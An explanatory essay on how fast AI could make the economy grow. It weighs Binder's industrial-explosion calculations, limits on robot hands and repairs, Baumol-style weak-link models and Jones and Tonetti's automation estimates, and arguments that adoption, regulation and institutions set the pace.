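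This faster estimate is much less certain than the first. It combines production methods from five different decades, and some of the savings come from building equipment that wears out sooner, which nobody has tested at this scale. Binder himself calls that part a grab bag of effects.

It also assumes that AI removes all the time companies spend waiting for regulators, which the simpler calculation does not need. Even if buildings came into use two years late and equipment half a year late, an economy that consumed nothing would still double in about 1.5 years. That is presumably why Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the notes to an interview with Binder, describes the economy as doubling yearly even under heavy regulation.

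But a regulator can also refuse a permit, and the equations don't account for that. Binder argues that some country would allow the robots because they would make it so much richer and better armed. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another, and if the United States held back, China might not. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last everywhere, but a weaker one to expect growth at full speed, because a country that allowed robots might still have to buy chips, robots and machine tools from countries that didn't.

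Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day, since production today serves people whose wants might not double every year. The replies under Binder's post mention arms races and grand ideological projects, which have no natural limit. Binder adds that anyone who consumed half of their output would soon fall behind a rival who reinvested everything. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rival would be more than twice as large after two years. The reader still objected that these are special scenarios rather than a normal continuation of today's economy.

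This objection is strong. Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, but his calculation doesn't show that they would. Vasco Grilo made a similar point in a comment on the interview (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". There are also few other calculations to compare with Binder's. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies of what an army of AI workers could build, and cites Binder's design for a solar power system as the only public example that comes to mind.

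### Could AI run the robots?

All of this assumes that AI able to do office work could also do physical work. Binder thinks it could, because some remote jobs already demand real-time control and good spatial awareness. He also notes that people have used remotely operated mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have since operated through robots. The arms were good enough for skilled work when a person controlled them, so the missing part was AI that could control them.

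Cotra also thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Lee disagrees, mainly because of the hand. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they struggle with simple handling tasks. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot train AI on it. The usual reply is that a robot could use other senses, much as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras.

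By late 2026 robots could do useful handling, but slowly. People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026) reports that the winning pair of robot hands at a Beijing contest that August picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, or nearly 17 seconds a screw. An assembly worker with a power tool needs only a few seconds for each. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people are also still faster than humanoid robots in car factories.

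In October, Audi was testing wheeled humanoid robots in Ingolstadt that take parts from bins and arrange them in the order the assembly line needs. *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. Competition among Chinese suppliers was making robot hands cheaper, but Wang (2026) reported the same month in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers had yet to show the hands could do factory work reliably at a competitive cost.

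Sales were nonetheless growing fast, but according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Using robots to greet visitors doesn't show that they can assemble a gearbox. The same site reports that Amazon has a large AI model running on 500 robots and that RoboForce, another company, has reached 99.9% success. If that means one failure per thousand attempts, a robot that handles 2,000 parts in a shift would still make two mistakes that somebody would have to fix.

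*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) bases a theory of growth on the gap between machines' cognitive and physical abilities. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. In the paper's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92 years.

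These dates are not credible. In the example, all the world's AI computing in 2025 amounts to 10²² operations a year, but a single server of the kind Binder describes performs nearly 10²⁴. About a million such servers would already reach the level at which robots take over physical work in the example. The order of events is more believable, and it matches AI's abilities in 2026, when it could prove famous theorems but was still slow at fastening screws.

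Robots' clumsy hands may also matter less than they seem to. Factories need dexterity partly because they were designed for human workers. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms, and Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. Rebuilding that much equipment would take time and money, but an economy doubling every year or two would be building most of its equipment new anyway.

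### Repairs and know-how

Lee worries as much about robots' durability as about their hands. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot's hourly cost depends on how long it lasts as well as its price. A $30,000 robot that lasted only a week of continuous work would cost about $179 an hour, six times the wage in Binder's example.

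Cotra answers that once robot bodies are good enough, production could follow a steady trend, as it did for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thinks repairs do not follow such a predictable pattern. Binder's calculation partly answers this, because it finds that growth would still be fast if robots cost ten times as much. Growth would not be fast if robots lasted only a week, because replacing them would cost several times the wages they saved.

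Lee's doubts come from watching robots in the street. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are basically boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, probably because of repairs, the staff needed to look after them and low profits. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took far longer than people expected.

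He also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and, as with Zeiss's mirrors, much of this knowledge is not written down.

Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, because the shortage of chips is so costly. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. Lee agrees that companies will try. His thought experiment makes the problem harder than it would be in reality, since the experts could still teach the AI if they were willing to train their replacements. But learning by trial and error is slow in a factory where one batch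 of chips takes months, and the input-output tables do not include that time.

Cotra and Lee were arguing about what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a stricter goal than an industrial explosion. It means AI with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years. They differ partly because Cotra allows for a second route, in which AI far cleverer than people skips ordinary robots and invents tiny self-copying machines.

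An industrial explosion could begin while people still did some of the work, so Lee's dates are not forecasts of when it would start. Cotra and Lee would change their minds on similar evidence. Cotra wants to see a graph of how quickly robot hands improve and a map of which jobs in the AI supply chain still need a person. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easy they are to repair.

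Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions from specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as progress, whether or not humanoid robots did the work. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper machines bolted to the floor, which do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries the parts over and fixes breakdowns. Production could then grow a lot, but every new factory, mine and telephone line would still need someone nearby to do the rest.

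## The case that tasks left to humans would hold growth back

If machines did 95% of the work in a factory and people did the rest, as Lee expects, output could rise twentyfold or hardly at all, depending on whether people could do enough of the remaining 5% to keep up with the machines. Many economists think the tasks left to people would keep growth slow for decades, even if AI were superb at everything else.

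To sell a smartphone, a company has to design it, manufacture it, advertise it, get it into shops and help customers when it breaks. If AI made design instant and free, the company still couldn't sell more phones than its factories could make. Manufacturing would then be the weak link, an essential task whose low output limits the output of the whole chain. Charles Jones, who used the phone as an example in a talk in May 2026, noted that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can still have only a modest effect.

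The idea goes back to the 1960s and the economist William Baumol's example of a string quartet. A quartet needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more per hour than one did then. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity rises slowly, and that slows the growth of the whole economy.

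In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They concluded that bottlenecks might hold growth down, but that growth could explode if AI did all the work of both production and research.

### Adding up the tasks

Economists usually describe weak links with this production function:

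Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The weight αᵢ measures how important that task is, and the weights add up to one. Σ means the sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another.

When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task with very little output then adds a large number to the sum, which lowers total output, and if any task produces nothing, total output is zero. A task with unlimited output adds nothing to the sum, so it stops being a constraint, but the other tasks still limit total output.

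At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ)

Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. The sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so total output is 1. If AI makes the output of two tasks unlimited, the sum falls to 0.98 and total output rises to 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If AI does the same for 80 tasks, the sum falls to 0.2 and total output rises fivefold.

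Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its economy. Infinite productivity in one sector therefore need not make the whole economy much richer. But the calculation covers only the tasks that software already does. AI is software that could also take over accounting, teaching and drug design, which are part of the other 98%.

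Much depends on how low the elasticity is. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which give figures between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also point to the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

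Jones says that today's economists have 100 million times the computing power economists had in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but an economist still has to choose which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who foresaw how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of ordinary 2% growth. Probably few would have. But AI may be able to choose which matrix to invert, which computers could not do during those fifty years.

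### Where the freed workers go

In the fivefold example, everyone who used to do the 80 automated tasks sits idle. If they moved to the 20 remaining tasks, each would have five times as many workers, and output would rise another fivefold, to 25 times the original level.

With a for the share of tasks that AI automates without limit, the general formulas are

gain with freed workers idle = (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ))

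gain with freed workers moved = (1/(1−a))^(1/(1−σ))

| Tasks automated | Elasticity | Output if freed workers are idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 80% | 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 0 | 1 times | 20 times |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

An elasticity of zero means that tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Even then, output could grow twentyfold if only one task in twenty still needed people, because workers from the other nineteen could move to that task. Binder uses this argument against the claim that a few human tasks would stop an industrial explosion.

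Much of the disagreement is about the difference between the last two columns. The idle column matches the view that AI will be an excellent tool for office work while everyone else carries on as before. People who expect millions of former office workers to take other jobs are thinking of the last column, where the gains are five or twenty times as large for the same elasticity.

The last column is too optimistic, however. It assumes that a former accountant can rewire a building as well as an electrician, that the workers need no extra tools, and that AI can do its tasks without using up anything scarce. It also assumes that people want more of everything, including whatever the remaining workers produce.

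Some of the movement happens within a single job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He attributes this to weak links. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so help with one task makes the rest of their work more valuable. This is only a partial test, because AI has not taken over all scan reading.

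### When machines become the limit

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work without limit. About two-thirds of national income goes to workers, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

That calculation holds everything else fixed, so it assumes the former office workers stay idle. The same formula can also cover the case where they take other jobs. Suppose cognitive work, physical work and machinery each account for a third of the economy, and there are as many office workers as physical workers.

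| What changes besides unlimited cognitive work | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 times |
| Office workers join the physical workers and double their number | 1.48 times |
| The number of physical workers becomes unlimited | 1.60 times |
| Physical workers and machinery both double | 2.38 times |

Moving the workers more than doubles the gain. But with existing machines and buildings, even an unlimited workforce could not raise output by more than 60%, and any further increase would require more machinery.

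The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a model around this argument, published in 2025. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which works out what to do, and a physical sector, which does it. AI grows as fast as computing does, but machines and human bodies grow more slowly. Since each sector needs the other, each further unit of intelligence adds less than the one before, until more of it makes almost no difference, which they call intelligence saturation. For example, a delivery company with perfect route planning still needs vans, and adding a second perfect planner would not increase the number of parcels it delivers.

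Saturation limits output at a given moment, and the limit rises as the stock of machinery grows. Kording and Marinescu therefore disagree with Binder less than they seem to. Binder also thinks that machinery limits output, but calculates that the stock of machinery could double every year or two if robots supplied the labour. If people had to supply it, a shortage of workers would again limit the growth of machinery, although former office workers would ease that shortage for a while.

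Research also has weak links. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern economist and one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion, argues that bottlenecks could limit growth even when AI automates research and development. He looks at how the cost of research divides between the tasks AI can do and those it can't.

Suppose thinking makes up 80% of the cost of research and experiments make up the rest. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited thinking would multiply research output by five. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, that would make technology advance about 3.3 times as fast at first. Advancing ten times as fast would take 21.5 times the research effort, which unlimited thinking could supply only if thinking made up more than 95% of the cost. It may make up that much in mathematics, where AI's results in 2026 were most impressive, but it certainly doesn't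 in drug trials.

If AI took over analysis, scientists could run more experiments, which would increase the gain from AI. But they would need more microscopes, reactors and patients, so research would face the same shortage of physical equipment as the rest of the economy.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

All the calculations so far assume that AI automates some tasks completely and at once. To find out what gradual automation has done in practice, Jones and Tonetti divided American productivity growth since 1950 into its sources in four steps.

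1. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry they studied. Each had to be something people could do and had already been doing in 1950.
2. They then asked it to judge, decade by decade, how far companies had automated each task. For private business as a whole, the answer was about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year companies automated 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.
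3. They assumed that companies first automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. Moravec's paradox makes this plausible, since machines tend to be good at the things that people find hard.
4. They combined these figures with official statistics to estimate how fast machines and people had improved at the tasks they did.

Their main equation is

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

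Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra machines and labour do not explain. For private business, it breaks down roughly as 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in percent a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People have hardly improved at all, in the sense that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

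Jones and Tonetti then considered what would have happened if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. By 2023, machines would have been extremely good at a third of all tasks, but people would have been doing the other two-thirds much as before, so better machines would have added almost nothing.

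This finding supports both sides. It suggests that automation has brought most of the growth of the past seventy years, so further automation could bring much more. It also suggests that this growth came from spreading machines to new tasks, and that improving machines at tasks they already do soon stops mattering.

The 87% depends heavily on what ChatGPT reported. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that tasks were automated only half as fast as it reported, the lead of machines over people shrank from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They give no figure for lost growth in that case, but with so small a lead the loss would be small. ChatGPT's answers from memory about which tasks American businesses had automated by 1960 are weak evidence for this. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times, but the answers could be consistent and still wrong. The result also depends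 on the elasticity. The loss is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 134% at 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti used the same model to project future growth. In it, automation raises output, some of that output goes into research, and research produces better machines, which take over more tasks. Research needs the same goods as everything else, so weak links slow both research and production.

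They ran it with two sets of numbers. In the March 2026 version, if machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration.

If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the second simulation passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so this result only means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the rate the United States actually had, so the economy would first have to reach that rate.

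In the slower simulation, whether the last tasks get automated makes very little difference until around 2100. Jones and Tonetti tried three endings: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the faster simulation, the same question determines whether incomes explode within about 35 years. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades are calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

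The gap between the two simulations comes from the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ. When Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. When Φ is above one and machines keep taking over tasks, growth explodes. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With the population growing by 1% a year, 0.95 gives 0.0095 ÷ 0.05, or growth of 19% a year. Even the slow simulation is therefore heading for extraordinary growth, but it takes more than a century to get there. The destination is also very uncertain. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%, and if it were slightly above one, there would be no limit. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely.

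The estimates also changed between versions. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quotes the February abstract, in which machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined. In the March abstract, they improved at least 3 points a year faster than people. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%. A further version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out in November. The basic pattern of slow and then faster growth has stayed the same, but any single date is unreliable.

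Jones expects something between the two simulations. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he writes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. This could mean that AI will not change the rate either. It could also mean that growth would have slowed without those inventions, because new ideas get harder to find, and that AI might keep it at 2% for a few more decades. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. He adds that changes can still be enormous if they take 30 years instead of 5.

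According to the note accompanying the translation, Anthropic approached Jones after he had finished the article, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026. He made his case for slow growth before he took the job, and it contradicts the forecasts of Anthropic's head, so there is little sign that the job influenced it.

### Why Moll and Imas expect single digits

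In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dispute bolder forecasts, quoting Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15% growth a year and an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

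They believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion too. But they object that such models leave out much of what happens in real economies.

They advise people to think about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. Over 15 years, an economy doubles if it grows by 4.7% a year, becomes about 4.2 times as large at 10%, and becomes ten times as large at 16.6%. Growth would also have to speed up gradually. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten just to double output in 15 years.

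For double-digit growth, Moll and Imas argue, five assumptions must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology advances explosively.

The second of these is Baumol's point again. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people won't buy a thousand times as much of it. They will spend the savings on other things, and if those are nursing care, restaurant meals or houses by the sea, the slow parts of the economy will become a larger share of it. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, goods that depend on a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs.

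The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, because Binder's industrial explosion would not need faster research. The explosion would still need the third assumption, since somebody would have to want all that output. Without capable robots, though, faster research is the most obvious remaining way to reach double-digit growth, and Moll and Imas are right that the research would then have to go very well.

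They have also bet money that real output per person in the United States will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A year of 12% growth would contradict their argument without losing them the bet. They point out that even *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's own research institute, reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario.

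### Replies about direction and pace

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey responds to an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He praises the paper as history but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind, because its basic parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago.

His main objection is that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model all new ideas go into one stock, which makes machines better at every task they can do. In the economy where AI has made 80 of 100 tasks unlimited, any further improvement in those 80 is worthless, while doubling the output of the other 20 doubles total output. The output of those 20 is also scarce, so whoever relieves a bottleneck can expect to be well paid.

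That is persuasive, but inventors have always been able to make money by relieving bottlenecks, and companies still automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. Coey's argument holds only if AI makes inventors much better at relieving bottlenecks than they have been. AI may well do this for technical problems, such as a robot hand that drops things, but not where an experiment simply takes a long time.

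Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model. These are AI systems that work alongside people and machines, and companies could buy more of them as needed. This would relieve the shortage of human labour wherever a digital worker could do the whole task. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, it amounts to faster automation, because machines in their model can already replace people completely in any task the machines are good enough to do. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

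Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks the elasticity between human and machine tasks matters much less than how soon machines can do the remaining human jobs, because elasticity becomes irrelevant once no human tasks are left. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti's own equations partly support him. As long as the capital share is steady, income per person in their model grows at roughly

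g = h + x ÷ (1 − σ)

where h is the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year, and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that companies automate each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 10% requires x to be about 6.7%, four times the historical rate. Growth of 30% requires about 21%. At that pace half of all remaining human tasks would disappear roughly every three and a half years, whereas at the historical pace it takes about 41 years. Lowering the elasticity all the way to zero raises the 21% to only about 30%, so the pace of automation does matter much more. Unlike the simplest weak-link examples, this model already lets freed workers move to other tasks.

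McCluskey's evidence for the faster pace is that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks, and he expects this trend to carry over to physical work. That expectation is the weakest part of his case, because the robots of 2026 were still slower than people at fastening screws, and four years is a short time in which to fix that and then build enough robots to matter. He may be right that the statistics Jones and Tonetti use, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show a change of trend, but that is not evidence that the trend has changed.

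Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with a different model, in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The result surprised Epoch AI's own researchers, but it is more plausible if automation is quick and the workers it frees move to other tasks. By the formula above, automating 30% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 roughly doubles output. If that took three years, growth would average 27% a year, then fall back unless AI automated more tasks. Growth can therefore be very fast for a few years even if weak links strongly limit output, although the doubling assumes that there is also enough machinery for everyone who changes jobs.

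### What freed workers cannot supply

Binder's arithmetic is strongest for tasks that need a person but not a particular person, because freed workers would be most useful there. Former office workers could become carers, teaching assistants or builders, and AI could train them and guide them on the job. A country with ten times as many carers would be much better at looking after people with dementia, even if machines could never do that work.

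Extra workers would help with machinery too, but only after a delay. To build factories and power lines, they need cranes, steel and transformers from other factories that are already busy. During that time, the available equipment limits what the extra workers can produce, as in the calculation where even an unlimited workforce raised output by only 60%.

No number of workers can create more land in central London or more copper in the ground. Workers can put up taller buildings and dig deeper mines, but each extra flat or tonne of copper tends to cost more. Extra workers also cannot give everyone positional goods, which are valued partly because only some people can have them. With a million more footballers and teachers, there would still be only one World Cup final, and not every child could have the best teacher.

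Waiting time is another limit. With more nurses and clinics, Gilead could have enrolled the volunteers for its lenacapavir trials sooner, but it would still have needed six months to find out whether an injection protected someone for that long.

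## The case that adoption and institutions set the pace

A machine that can do a task makes no difference until people use it, which can take decades. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of London Underground train drivers, who earn close to twice the national median even though the technology to replace some or all of their work has existed for decades. If AI is adopted as slowly, how quickly companies, governments and ordinary people change their habits will matter more than what AI can do.

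The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they would expect the same timescale even if AI kept improving rapidly. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence against their main forecast.

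### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples of each stage and of what slows it down.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
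| Innovation | Companies turn the method into a product | An AI code editor | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the product | Someone builds a simple app with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Software tailored to each person | Many people have to agree to the change |

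The gap between ability and reliability was still wide in 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to AI researchers, described tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Suppose an AI system handles 70% of a company's invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with the same kinds of invoice, the company can give it those and leave the rest to its staff. If it fails at random, somebody has to check every invoice, and much of the saving disappears. Narayanan found that none of the standard tests his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

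A company's own tests can also mislead. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to a passage from the original essay quoted in *Lab vs. Life*.

Users can be slow to adopt a good product even when they already have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. Use then jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat the 1% as evidence of slow adoption, but the jump shows that better design can sometimes remove such a barrier in weeks.

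Adaptation is less predictable because no single user controls it. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the benefits of modernising it would be enormous and obvious.

Slow adoption can also slow invention, because AI learns some skills only through real-world practice. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player after three hours of games against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken two decades to develop. Waymo had to try each version on real streets before it could improve the next.

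Although Narayanan calls AI a "normal" technology, he agreed in his July 2026 talk that AI able to do a wide range of economically valuable tasks may already exist. He was certain that society would get the benefits, but expected this to take a couple of decades, as companies connect AI to their old systems, teach it what their experts know and persuade governments to change the rules. He allowed one exception, a sudden break such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

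He also told his audience that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of science. A few months later, AI proved famous conjectures, which makes that claim hard to defend. The proofs don't undermine his forecast of a long delay, because it rests mainly on the later stages.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will study bottlenecks and how to remove them. They criticise people who cite slow drug trials without asking whether anyone could speed them up. Their forecast of decades therefore assumes a normal amount of reform, and unusually determined governments might do better.

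### Rules, politics and needs

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado examined what was holding back several large industries. Land-use rules were the main obstacle in American housing. Energy and transport projects were held up by permitting, and drug trials had become enormously expensive, largely for reasons other than science. Dourado argued that computers, the internet and mobile phones had not removed these obstacles and that AI would not either. According to an article in The Gradient that discusses his argument, housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of the American economy. Dourado expected AI to transform the media, but he put their share of world output at perhaps 2%.

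He knows such predictions can fail. As a teenager he watched one of the first online videos, which ran at about one frame a second, and decided the idea would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add little to economic growth.

Housing shows how a rule can keep consumers from benefiting from better technology. Suppose a house in an expensive city sells for $500,000, of which $200,000 pays for construction and $300,000 for land with permission to build. Robots then cut the cost of construction by 90%, a saving of $180,000. If the city allows no more houses than before, buyers will still bid about $500,000. The price of the land will rise to about $480,000, so landowners will get almost all of the saving.

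Dourado assumes the rules will stay the same, but governments do relax rules when they want something badly enough, as they have done in wartime. Cheap construction would also give landowners and builders more reason to campaign for permits. But AI could help their opponents too. The journalist Callum Williams, quoted in The Gradient, imagines someone using GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection to a building in five minutes. An official would then have to answer it, though the official could also use AI.

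Politics can block a project even where the law allows it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AI would soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, water workers don't want to lose their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

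"No way" is too strong, because some cities have overcome it. According to the Asian Development Bank, the water utility in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, lost 72% of its water to leaks and theft in 1993 and only about 6% by 2008. It used ordinary pipes and meters, foreign aid, and a determined director who made powerful customers pay their bills. AI could have helped find the leaks, and a richer city could have compensated more of the people who lost out. But the work took about fifteen years with technology that already existed, so Fukuyama is right that a better design would not have helped much.

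Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, asks what people would want all the extra output for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a problem stops driving growth once technology has solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people worked about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light; by the late twentieth century, they worked less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of the British economy, and printing, which once put Europe's scribes out of work, is 0.5%.

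This resembles Baumol's argument that spending moves towards whatever remains slow and expensive, which Coyle expects to be human relationships and trust. She adds that a discovery's value depends on how much people need it, which an AI company's test scores can't measure. Her argument applies better to rich countries than to poor ones. A family without electricity still needs the reading light that Londoners already have. An economy could grow for many years just by delivering old solutions to people who don't have them.

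### Steam, electricity and computers

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts collected estimates of how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and by how much, in *Artificial Intelligence as a General-Purpose Technology* (2021). They measure how much each technology added to annual growth in output per hour of work, through both extra equipment and more efficient production.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to growth each year |
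|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
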